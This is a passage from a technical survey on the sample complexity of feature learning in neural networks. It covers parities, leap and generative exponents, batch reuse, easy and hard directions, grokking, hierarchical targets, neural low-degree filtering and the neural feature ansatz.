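Three hidden neurons and a constant are enough, and a parity of k bits needs k neurons and a constant. (All of them point in the same direction, because on binary inputs the parity depends only on s. The central subspace isn't unique on such inputs, so the goal is to recover the set of relevant coordinates.)

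In principle, a learner also needs few examples. In 10,000 dimensions there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples of coordinates. A wrong triple has a one-half chance of matching each label, so after 60 examples the right triple is almost certainly the only one that fits them all.

The gradient at the start of training contains little of this information. Since x₁² = 1, the average of x₁x₂x₃ σ′(w·x) x₁ is the average of x₂x₃ σ′(w·x), which for a smooth activation is roughly proportional to w₂w₃. With typical weights of 0.01, the average gradient for w₁ is about 0.0001. An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so the gradient exceeds this error only when n is above about 10⁸, or d². For k bits, the gradient is proportional to a product of k − 1 small weights, so detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples, or 10¹⁶ for five bits.

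Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained a variety of networks on parities. On small problems the networks learned abruptly, after a number of steps that grew as d raised to a power of order k. Before this jump, gradient descent steadily amplifies the difference between the pushes on relevant and irrelevant weights, while the loss and the error rate show no progress. In the calculation above, the push on an irrelevant weight such as w₄ is proportional to w₁w₂w₃w₄, about 10,000 times smaller than the push on w₁. Barak and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the weights wander at random until they happen on the right bits.

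Special-purpose algorithms can do better than gradient descent. Parity is a linear function in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the bits it depends on from slightly more than d examples. Gaussian elimination fails when even a small fraction of the labels is wrong.

### Staircases

Adding terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. *Learning latent low-dimensional functions with neural networks* (Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both depend on the same three bits and have degree three. Online SGD learns the sum in order d steps but needs order d², up to logarithms, for the product alone.

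The reason is visible in the pushes on a neuron's first three weights. The table gives the leading term of each, without constant factors.

| Weight | Push from x₁x₂x₃ | Push from x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

Suppose a network's weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ all start near zero. If the target is the product x₁x₂x₃, the gradient on each weight is tiny, and the network starts close to a saddle point of the loss. If the target is the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term makes w₁ grow at once. A large w₁ then increases the gradient on w₂, and the two together increase the gradient on w₃. Such a target is called a staircase because learning each term helps the network learn the next.

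Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a target's leap. When the target's products are put in some order, each one introduces a number of coordinates that do not appear in the earlier ones. The largest of these numbers depends on the order, and the leap is its smallest possible value. The staircase above has leap 1, x₁ + x₂ + x₂x₃x₄ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3.

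One conjecture is that, up to logarithms, online SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target of leap L, or order d steps if L is 1. Adding terms to a target can therefore reduce the number of steps SGD needs if they lower its leap, but the extra terms don't help a kernel that treats all directions alike.

| Target | Examples for the kernel | Examples for online SGD |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | d⁶ | d⁵ |
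| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | d⁶ | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | d⁶ | d |

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and sums of nested products such as x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. Their procedure trains the two layers separately and adds a projection of the weights. If the number of training steps for the inner weights falls below d^(L−1) by more than logarithmic factors, training the readout cannot fit the target. With enough steps, the inner weights move from one saddle to the next and align with a few more coordinates each time.

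The conjecture allows exceptions. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, but each neuron's three weights stay exactly equal throughout training, and in the limit of large width and dimension the error does not go to zero. Such exceptions require an exact coincidence among the coefficients.

With Gaussian inputs, the leap also depends on the choice of axes. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ appears to have leap 1. In the rotated coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 it becomes

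√2 u₁ + ½u₁² − ½u₂²,

where u₂ appears only squared, so the leap is 2. Gaussian inputs favor no axes, so the largest leap over all rotations is the relevant one.

Approximation and estimation bounds can miss these differences. Misiakiewicz gives the example of two smooth functions of one projection t, tanh(t) and tanh(t) − 3.422 tanh³(t) + 2.551 tanh⁵(t). Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep networks can estimate both from n noisy examples with an error close to 1/n, if we can find the best-fitting network. The first function has leap 1 and the second has leap 5, so in d dimensions SGD is expected to need on the order of d steps for the first and d⁴ for the second. With d = 500 and constant factors ignored, that is 500 steps and 62.5 billion steps.

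### What the size of a label reveals

These large numbers are for online SGD on the squared error, and for many targets other methods need far fewer examples. Consider y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x is a projection of a Gaussian input. Its information exponent is 3, so online SGD needs about d² examples. But since

z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)²,

a label above 2 means that z is above 2. We can keep only the examples with such labels, about 2.3 percent of the total, and average their inputs. The result is 2.37u plus noise. With ten examples per dimension the noise has length 2.1, so the average already points within about 41 degrees of u. More examples per dimension make the angle as small as we like, so order d examples are enough.

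Suppose x is standard Gaussian and the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the component of x along one direction. The first gradient misses this direction because it only multiplies labels by functions of x and averages. The average of yx is zero, since examples with large labels cancel against those with small ones. A nonlinear transformation of the labels can prevent this cancellation. If we cube the labels, for example, the average of y³z is 324.

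*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of He_k(z) given y is not always zero. Sliced inverse regression has used the k = 1 average since 1991.

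| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
| z² | 2 | 2 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 |

An even link function cannot have generative exponent 1, because z and −z give the same label. But for the last link in the table, a label above 3 still implies that |z| exceeds 2.45. Inputs with such labels therefore vary more than usual along u, so the top eigenvector of their second-moment matrix estimates u.

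Every polynomial link has a generative exponent k* of at most 2, but smooth links exist for every value of k*. Damian and colleagues proved that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(k*/2) examples: those that use the data only through averages of limited precision, and those that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. They also found an efficient algorithm that needs no more than this, or order d if k* is 1 or 2. Exhaustive search over directions needs only order d examples for any k*, so an exponent above 2 is evidence that efficient algorithms need more examples than it takes to determine the direction.

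### Using the same examples twice

Gradient descent transforms the labels by itself when it reuses examples. One step on a batch of n examples adds a multiple of y_i x_i/n to w for each example i. When example i comes up again, the neuron's input w·x_i includes a term proportional to y_i‖x_i‖²/n. Since ‖x_i‖² is about d, this term does not vanish when n is of order d. The second gradient multiplies y_i by σ′(w·x_i), which now also depends on y_i, so the product is a nonlinear function of the label. If σ′ has a quadratic part, that function includes y_i³. A fresh example has not influenced w, so its label enters the gradient untransformed.

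Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, trained one ReLU neuron on the target z³ − 3z in 5,000 dimensions, with 15,000 examples per batch. Two steps on the same batch gave the neuron a clear overlap with the target direction, while steps on fresh batches gave it none, despite using more data in total. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, neither method found the direction within a few steps.

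Their theorem explains both results. Given a suitable activation, enough neurons and order d examples, two steps on the same batch find every direction v for which the average of F(y)(v·x) is nonzero for some polynomial F. If this average is zero for every analytic F and every relevant direction, no fixed number of steps finds any of those directions. The theorem disproves a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing batches could lower the number of examples needed only to about d^(L/2).

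Weak recovery alone does not give a good fit. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer network can reach a vanishing test error on any single-index polynomial from order d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their SGD variant trains the layers separately, reuses examples, and gives each neuron its own polynomial activation. In an experiment with 1,024 ordinary ReLU neurons and a target proportional to the cubic z³ − 3z, taking repeated steps on one batch gave a low test error with roughly d examples, while online SGD failed to achieve even weak recovery with more than d² examples.

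Transforming the labels doesn't help with parity. A parity label y takes only two values, so any function of it has the form a + by, and the generative exponent stays at k.

### Several directions in sequence

When a target depends on more than one direction, finding some of them can make the others easier to find. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) expresses this effect as an exact exponent, the generative leap k*, which is defined in rounds. The first round finds the lowest degree at which some transformation of the label reveals a direction, and collects all the directions revealed at that degree. Each later round treats the projections onto the directions already found as part of the label and repeats the process, until no directions remain. k* is the highest degree that any round requires.

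For inputs in d dimensions and a target with generative leap k*, algorithms based on low-degree polynomials need about d^(k*/2) examples, or order d if k* is below 2. Damian and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the whole subspace from this many examples without knowing the link function. In each round, it uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from pairs of examples. The generative leap is at most 2 for all polynomials and for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks of any depth.

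For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the number of examples needed depends on whether the label is the product x₁x₂x₃ or only its sign. A large value of |x₁x₂x₃| makes it likely that all three factors are large, so the product has a generative leap of 2 and order d examples are enough. The sign is the parity of the three factors' signs and carries no information about their sizes. It has a generative leap of 3 and needs about d^1.5 examples. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is a million examples for the sign and 10,000 for the product.

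Finding the directions that the target z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃) depends on takes two rounds. The label gives information about the size of z₁, but at degree two it gives none about z₂ or z₃. Once we know z₁, we can subtract z₁² and multiply by the sign of z₁, which leaves sign(z₂z₃). The degree-two part of sign(z₂z₃) reveals the other two directions.

### Order d examples for a trained network

Algorithms designed for multi-index models can find the subspace of most common targets from order d examples. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can do the same for generic polynomial targets, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Their theorem requires a single transformation of the label, the one that the loss function supplies, to reveal all r directions at degree two. This excludes targets that reveal their directions in stages, such as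 z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃).

The proof starts from very small inner weights and an activation that is quadratic near zero. The network's output is then close to zero, and with suitable weight decay each gradient step multiplies every neuron's weight vector by approximately the same matrix,

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where ℓ_i is the slope of the loss at output zero for label y_i. With unlimited data and ℓ_i averaging zero, this matrix has r nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the central subspace. With n examples, the other eigenvalues are of order √(d/n) instead of zero. Repeated multiplication shrinks the noise relative to the relevant directions.

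Each gradient step also shrinks the weaker relevant directions relative to the strongest. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant eigenvalue, T steps reduce the weakest direction by a factor of κ^T compared with the strongest, so after too many steps all neurons point the same way. If there are too few steps, noise still dominates. Removing it takes about d^(1+1/T) examples, which is d² for one step and d^1.25 for four. The best compromise is to stop after about √(log d/log κ) steps. This number grows with d, so no fixed number of steps achieves the compromise for all d.

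The factors that the theorem leaves out are not small at realistic sizes. One of them, d^(2√(log κ/log d)), is about 160 for κ = 2 and d = 10,000 dimensions.

Whether the method works can depend on the loss. Suppose the target is the sum of z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3 and the same polynomial in z₂, which has information exponent 4. With the squared error, the slope of the loss is proportional to the label, so the matrix has no relevant eigenvectors on average. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits its slope. It therefore replaces each label with a clipped version, which reveals both directions at degree two.

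### Easy and hard directions

Montanari and Wang asked for the exact number of examples per dimension, n/d, at which ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset begins to find the directions. They first split the central subspace into an easy part and a hard part. Along a hard direction, the average of the projection is zero even when we know both the label and the projections onto all the easy directions. ("Hard" here does not mean computationally intractable.)

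If h(z₁, z₂) is symmetric, meaning that swapping its arguments leaves it unchanged, the direction z₁ − z₂ is hard. The swap reverses the sign of z₁ − z₂ but preserves the label and z₁ + z₂, so given those two values, both signs are equally likely. The direction z₁ + z₂ is easy for a generic symmetric h. In the example z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, the easy direction is u₁ and the hard direction is u₂, which appears only squared.

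Gradient descent finds the easy directions in a number of steps that does not grow with d. During this phase, the weights' overlap with the hard directions tends to zero as d grows, though the network may already overfit the training data. To see what can happen next, Montanari and Wang studied the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downward, so moving along it can lower the loss even where the gradient is almost zero.

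For one neuron, the Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, with weights that depend on the labels, much like Zhang and colleagues' matrix. Most of its eigenvalues form a continuous band whose eigenvectors are essentially noise. When n/d exceeds a critical value, a negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector has a non-vanishing overlap with the hard directions. Below that value, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such an overlap.

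Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering u from labels y = (u·x)², and its only relevant direction is hard. For a single neuron trained with the Huber loss and the GeLU activation, a smooth variant of ReLU, the predicted critical value is about 6.0 examples per dimension. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate rose from near zero to near one around that number. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, which in 4,000 dimensions is 2,000 examples, compared with about 24,000 for the neuron.

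Gradient descent needs more examples because the loss and the activation determine how the Hessian weights each example, and this weighting is not the best one for detecting u. Using a flattened quadratic as the activation lowers the critical value to about 3.6. Starting the GeLU neuron from the best spectral estimate instead of random weights reduces the number of examples needed about fivefold. Early training raises the GeLU neuron's critical value from about 4.35 at the start to about 5.85 after ten steps.

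The results about the Hessian are rigorous for any fixed number of steps as d goes to infinity. The claim that gradient descent then follows the informative eigenvector is heuristic. The overlap starts at about 1/√d, so it takes on the order of log d steps to reach a constant size, and the theorems don't cover a number of steps that grows with d. Simulations support the claim, but there is no proof yet.

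### A late drop in test error

The two phases can produce grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and improves on new data only much later. Montanari and Wang trained the GeLU neuron on phase retrieval in 5,000 dimensions with 17.5 examples per dimension. The training loss fell early, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the neuron remained almost perpendicular to u. After about 80 steps, the neuron turned toward u and the test loss dropped to the level of the training loss.

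The delay depended on the number of examples. With 50 per dimension, the neuron learned quickly and the gap between training and test loss was negligible. With 15, the drop came after about 100 steps, and with 10, after about 300. With 5, which is below the critical value, the neuron never found the direction. Just above the critical value, the informative eigenvalue lies close to the band of noise, so escape along its eigenvector is slow.

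In the run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the neuron aligned almost exactly with u, but both losses leveled off at about 0.6 because a single GeLU neuron cannot match (u·x)², which is even. Random-feature networks, by contrast, can fit a target without aligning with the directions it depends on.

### What extra width changes

Width helps most when it gives the network more chances of good initial weights. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies parities learned from a fixed dataset. In this setting, a lower bound for gradient-based training becomes a trade-off among network size, number of examples, training time and luck. A wider network trains more neurons in parallel, so it is more likely to contain one whose initial weights suit the target. Edelman and colleagues call these neurons lottery tickets and find they learn from fewer examples.

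Sparse initial weights make such neurons more common. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on 20 of 200 bits, chosen at random. The chance that these include all three relevant bits is about 1 in 1,150, so a network of 100 neurons probably has no such neuron, while a network of 10,000 has about nine. Each of them starts with larger weights on the relevant bits than a neuron that spreads its weights over all 200. The gain shrinks as k grows, and for six relevant bits the chance falls to about 1 in 2 million.

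For phase retrieval, Montanari and Wang found that five GeLU neurons needed about 3.5 examples per dimension instead of 6, counting a run as a success if at least one neuron found the direction. In 1,000 dimensions they tested widths only up to 10, and they could not tell whether the number keeps falling as width grows. When they increased the width in proportion to the dimension, from 4 neurons in 400 dimensions to 12 in 1,200, the number of examples needed per dimension rose slightly. Their theory covers a single neuron and the limit of large width, but not the widths in between.

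Whether a direction is hard to learn depends only on the target and the distribution of the inputs, so extra width does not make a hard direction easy. A fixed number of gradient steps misses a hard direction at every fixed width. Learning generic polynomial targets from about d examples does not require great width either. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the required width grows more slowly than any power of d and serves mainly to fit the link function.

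### From the subspace to individual neurons

Suppose the target is a sum of teacher neurons, such as ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and we want each trained neuron to match one of them. This target is symmetric, so gradient descent finds z₁ + z₂ first. Until it finds another direction, the relevant part of every trained neuron lies 45 degrees from both teacher neurons. To match them individually, which researchers call specialization, gradient descent must also find the hard direction z₁ − z₂.

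Noise in the labels can make these directions much harder to find. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds large gaps between the number of examples that suffice in principle for specialization and the number that efficient algorithms need. Such gaps also appear for single-index targets with symmetric links when the noise is strong, for the same structural reason.

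Teacher neurons of unequal strength are easier to separate. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study targets of the form

Σ_k a_k g_k(w*_k·x),

where the directions w*_k are perpendicular and the strengths a_k decrease like k^(−γ). The functions g_k are even and have a nonzero degree-two part. A spectral method finds the individual directions one after another, up to sign and order, and the k-th becomes detectable at about k^(2γ)d examples. If the strengths are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the second direction needs about four times as many examples as the first, and the tenth about a hundred times as many. Defilippis and colleagues show that gradient descent with a small step size and a suitably regularized loss can behave like this method.

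The method separates the directions because unequal strengths give unequal eigenvalues, so each eigenvector corresponds to one teacher neuron. When two teacher neurons have the same strength and the same link, their eigenvalues are equal, and the eigenvectors determine only the plane spanned by the two neurons' directions. Separating the neurons then requires terms of higher degree, as in x₁⁴ + x₂⁴.

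A network can learn the target without matching its individual directions, even when those directions are identifiable. For the target x₁² + ½x₂² and the squared error, the two relevant eigenvalues differ by a factor of 2. If a neuron's relevant part starts midway between the two axes, then after four steps of Zhang and colleagues' method it has 16 times as much weight on the first axis as on the second and lies less than 4 degrees from the first. Other neurons start at different angles and keep slightly different mixtures of the two directions. Few if any neurons point along the second axis, but together they span the plane, and the readout can combine them to fit both terms.

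## Deep networks and features that are not input directions

A target can depend on every direction of the input and still on only one number. With Gaussian inputs and an even d, let

q(x) = (S₁ − S₂)/√(2d),

where S₁ is the sum of the squares of the first d/2 coordinates and S₂ is the same sum for the rest. Let the target be g(q(x)) for some function g of one variable. Changing any coordinate changes q, so the central subspace is the whole input space. If the target is q itself, its AGOP is 2/d times the identity matrix, so all eigenvalues are equal and no direction stands out. Yet anyone who knew q could fit the target as a function of a single variable.

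The function q has the form xᵀAx, where A is a diagonal matrix. Every function of this form is linear in the products x_i x_j. An input with 1000 coordinates has 500,500 different products, and the entries of A define one direction in the space of these products. We can therefore still speak of a relevant direction, but in a space of nonlinear functions of the input. Researchers call a function like q a nonlinear feature.

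A hidden layer has recovered such a feature if the inputs to its neurons depend on x only through the feature, up to a small error. It isn't enough for some readout to extract the feature from the layer, because a readout of a wide random layer can already do this for any quadratic function.

By the universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer can already approximate g(xᵀAx) on any bounded region, so adding a second can only reduce the number of neurons or examples needed. With two hidden layers, the first can compute the squares of the coordinates, and the second can add them up and apply g. A single hidden layer has to build g(xᵀAx) directly from functions of single projections.

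### The cost of a single hidden layer

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on that cost. (Theorists count layers of weights, so a three-layer network has two hidden layers and a two-layer network has one.) The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and the target is ReLU(q) minus its mean, apart from a rotation and a rescaling of q. If a two-layer network has a mean squared error of ε, its width or its largest weight must be at least

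C₁(dε)^(C₂/√ε),

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. At a fixed ε this is a fixed power of d, but reducing ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. If ε shrinks like d^(−1/6), the exponent grows without limit, so no power of d is enough. Gradient descent on a three-layer network reaches an error of that order from slightly more than d⁴ examples. The bound doesn't contradict universal approximation, which allows the width to depend on d and ε in any way.

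Earlier proofs that deep networks have an advantage over shallow ones considered only what the networks can represent. Matus Telgarsky, for example, constructed rapidly oscillating functions that deep networks can represent with far fewer units than shallow networks need. Nichani and colleagues point out that gradient descent often fails to learn such functions, so these proofs don't show whether depth helps when networks are trained.

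### Learning quadratic features

In their upper bound, the first layer keeps its random weights. Write s(x) for its output. The second layer's weights start at zero, and one gradient step makes each neuron's weight vector a multiple of the average of f*(x)s(x). The neuron's input at a new point x′ is then proportional to

φ(x′) = average over x of f*(x)K(x, x′),

where K(x, x′) is the similarity of x and x′ in the random layer. Every second-layer neuron receives this one number, up to its own factor.

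Averaging against K multiplies the degree-k part of the target by a factor of order d^(−k). The target is even and has mean zero, so its degree-two part dominates φ. If no small group of eigenvalues of A dominates, q is a sum of many small contributions, so it is nearly normal. The degree-two part of g(q) is then close to q times the average slope of g, by an approximate version of Stein's lemma. So φ is nearly proportional to q and has order 1/d². The noise from n examples is of order 1/√n, which is why about d⁴ examples are needed. Training the readout then fits g as a function of one variable.

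When g is a polynomial of degree p, kernel methods need about d^(2p) examples, whereas the figure of d⁴ examples does not depend on p. For p = 4 and d = 100, kernel methods need 10¹⁶ examples instead of 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. Nichani and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples two-layer networks need is also a power of d that grows with p. Their theorem requires g to have a nonzero average slope, and it excludes matrices A of low rank, for which the target would be an ordinary multi-index model.

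The first-layer Gram matrix WᵀW never changes in this procedure, so a network can learn the feature its target depends on while its first layer stays random.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features*, extended the result to targets g(q₁, …, q_r) with r uncorrelated quadratic features. If g has a sizable linear part, one gradient step finds only one combination of the features, as it finds only one direction in a two-layer network. They therefore assume that the linear part is almost zero, as in the sum of the squares of the q_i, and start the second layer from small random weights. The step then multiplies each neuron's weight vector by the matrix

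(1/n) Σ_i y_i s(x_i)s(x_i)ᵀ,

which is like the matrix in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, with hidden activities in place of inputs. The neurons get different pushes, which together reveal the span of all r features. This takes about d⁴ examples when r is small, and kernels again need d^(2p), so the advantage begins at p = 3.

After this step, the network can learn a different polynomial of the same features, and the number of new examples it needs does not grow with d. As with Damian and colleagues' two-layer network, this transfer is good evidence that the hidden layer has recovered the features. But the theorem guarantees little at realistic sizes. It requires a first layer of about d⁶ neurons, or 10¹² for d = 100. Its error bound also contains the term r^(p+2)/d^(1/6), which more data cannot reduce. For two features and a cubic g in 1000 dimensions, this term is about 10, while the target's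 mean square is of order 1.

### Reducing the dimension in stages

A hierarchical target is a composition of several such steps. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) describes the aim as a composition of "easy" functions that is hard to learn as a whole. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, study targets of the form

f*(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = Σ_i a_i P(w*_i·x)/√(d^ε).

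The sum runs over d^ε perpendicular directions w*_i, where ε lies between 0 and 1, and P is a polynomial of degree k. The number of relevant directions now grows with d. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = ½, the target depends on 100 projections, but only through the single number h that combines them.

Recovery means something different at each layer. The first layer has to find the span of the w*_i. The second layer has to compute h, so that two inputs with the same value of h get nearly the same representation even if their projections differ. The readout then fits g.

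We can estimate how many examples each stage needs by counting its unknowns. The directions have d^(1+ε) coordinates in total, and a polynomial of degree k in d^ε variables has about d^(kε) coefficients. Fitting g takes few more examples because g is a function of one variable.

Dandi and colleagues' main example uses ε = ½, g = tanh and P = He₂ + He₃. The table compares three methods, omitting constant factors.

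| Method | What it can fit | Examples | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | the quadratic part | d² | 10⁸ |
| Kernel | the cubic part as well | d³ | 10¹² |
| Two-layer network | the quadratic and cubic parts | d^1.5 | 10⁶ |
| Two-layer network | the next part, of degree six | d³ | 10¹² |
| Three-layer network | the whole target | d^1.5 | 10⁶ |

Both networks find the 100 projections from about a million examples. The two-layer network then has to fit tanh(h) as a polynomial in 100 variables, so it still needs more examples for every additional degree. The three-layer network computes h first and then only has to fit tanh as a function of one variable. The figures for the two-layer network come from a heuristic argument that treats it, after feature learning, as a random-feature model on the recovered projections.

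Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer counts for a training procedure that trains the first layer on fresh batches, resets the second layer and gives it one large step, then fits the readout by ridge regression. The second-layer step multiplies the gradient by the inverse covariance of the hidden activities. Without this preconditioning, the second stage would need about d^(2kε) examples, which is d³ in the example. The proof also sets every a_i to 1 and assumes that g has a linear part but no Hermite components of degrees 2 to k. Dandi and colleagues regard this condition on g as technical, but tanh has a component of degree three, so the theorem as stated does not cover the main example.

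For deeper targets, they proved only that a network can learn the next feature if it already has a perfect copy of the lower features.

### Neural low-degree filtering

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proposes one mechanism for networks of any depth. It starts from gradient descent that trains the layers in order on the squared error. All weights start very small, and each layer's are much smaller than those of the layer below. Early in training the neurons then hardly affect one another. If z is the output of the layer below, a step of size η changes a neuron's weight vector w by approximately

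η(c₀u + c₁Cw), with u = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z_i and C = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The numbers c₀ and c₁ depend on the neuron's random start. Repeated steps amplify the eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Neural low-degree filtering replaces training with this calculation:

1. Compute u and C from the current representation z.
2. Project z onto u and the leading eigenvectors of C.
3. Pass the projections through a random nonlinear layer to get the next z.
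4. Repeat for each layer, then fit a readout.

The method finds a feature only if its square correlates with the label. Take the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ with inputs of −1 and 1. The square of any linear function of the inputs is uncorrelated with this target, so a first round on the raw inputs finds nothing. Suppose instead that z contains products of pairs. Then

(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄,

which does correlate with the label. The price is a search among about d²/2 products instead of d coordinates, and so more noise. In general, a feature emerges when the correlation between its square and the label exceeds the noise, which depends on the effective number of dimensions in the current representation. Depth therefore helps with compositions whose intermediate steps leave a detectable trace of low degree in the labels, and not with compositions in general.

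The paper illustrates this with a target that applies a quadratic function to d^ε random polynomial features of degree k, then applies a function of one variable to the result. It predicts that learning this target requires d^(k+ε) examples. For k = 2 and ε = ½ in 100 dimensions, that is 100,000 examples, while a fixed kernel needs about 100 million to do better than guessing. In simulations with 80 to 140 dimensions, the error fell when the number of examples was near the prediction. With 100 dimensions and a million examples, ten eigenvalues were separated from the rest, one for each of the ten features.

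*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* presents recovery at this scale as proved. For a closely related method on the same target, *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for ε below ⅓ but only conjectures that the leading eigenvectors recover the features. The simulations with ε = ½ are outside that range.

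The researchers also tested the filtering on separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. It did better than random features, and its convolutional version produced color and edge filters like those of trained networks. With little data or few training steps, it matched or exceeded gradient descent, but gradient descent did better with more of both. The researchers also closely predicted how many images each eigenvector needs before it settles. That test compares the method with its own results on 60,000 images, so it supports the noise calculation but not the claim that trained networks learn the same features.

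The approximation also covers only the start of training and second-order correlations. The researchers offer it as a model of feature learning, not as a competitive training method.

### Does this carry over to ordinary training?

All these proofs train one layer at a time, on inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. Practitioners train all layers together, on data with much more structure. Joint training could be worse because each layer has to learn from features that are still changing, or better because errors at the top can be used to correct the layers below. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li called this advantage backward feature correction.

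Simulations give some support for the layer-wise picture. On a target like the tanh example, Dandi and colleagues found that layer-wise training did better than the predicted limit for two-layer networks, and that ordinary backpropagation through all three layers did about as well as layer-wise training. With both methods, each hidden layer's overlap with its target features rose at around d^1.5 examples, though the first layer also kept sizable irrelevant components.

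Evidence on the order in which layers learn is mixed. According to *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), shallower layers converge before deeper ones under ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, however, the overlap between a network's features and those of low-degree filtering rose in clear steps, layer by layer, only when the researchers trained the layers separately rather than jointly.

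*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* gives a proof for joint training. The model's input is an array of d^K Gaussian numbers. Each of K layers combines the numbers along one axis of the array, using a single shared direction, and applies a nonlinear function. For K = 2, the first layer reduces each column of a table to one number, and the second reduces the resulting row to one number. Online SGD on all layers at once recovers every direction from about d^(K−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. This is fewer than the d^K numbers in each input, because the shared directions contain only Kd unknown numbers.

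The theorem requires a favorable random start, which has a constant probability if the signs of the initial overlaps are right. It also requires a loss that rewards correlation with the target. The squared error adds a term for the size of the network's output, like the one that pushed neurons away from the relevant direction when inputs were correlated. For K above 2, this term outweighs the early signal. In simulations with K = 3 and d = 64, training on the correlation recovered every direction in all ten runs, while training on the squared error did so in three of ten. Joint training can therefore work without a layer-wise schedule, but in this model it becomes unreliable with the squared error, the loss used in most of the theory.

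The Gaussian assumption matters because the proofs treat intermediate features as nearly normal. Dandi and colleagues warn that for other data, high-degree polynomials may depend mostly on a few directions and take extreme values, which would invalidate the counting of unknowns. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, avoid the assumption. Their data are strings of symbols that a random grammar generates level by level, and they prove that a deep convolutional network can efficiently learn to classify them. The proof requires that the labels give each intermediate layer a clean signal and that the features at that level be at least weakly identifiable from that signal. The layers are still trained one at a time.

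## Judging whether a trained network has learned the right features

The proofs about feature recovery assume special training schedules and simple inputs, so we have to measure what a network trained in the ordinary way has learned. Researchers mainly do this by comparing a layer's weights with the gradients of the fitted function, or by measuring how much the features changed during training.

### The neural feature ansatz

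Radhakrishnan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Science* in 2024, proposed that training brings weights and gradients into line. An ansatz is an assumed form that one then tests. Their neural feature ansatz is that in a trained network

WᵀW is proportional to M^α,

where M is the AGOP of the fitted function and α is a positive power. For a deeper layer, W contains that layer's weights and M uses the gradients with respect to that layer's input. Taking a power of M keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to the power α. The first version of the paper had α = 1. Later work often uses α = ½, as *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) does.

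An arbitrary fit can violate the ansatz. In the three-neuron network for x₁², the diagonal entries of WᵀW are 2 and 3, while those of M are 4 and 0, so no power of M is proportional to WᵀW.

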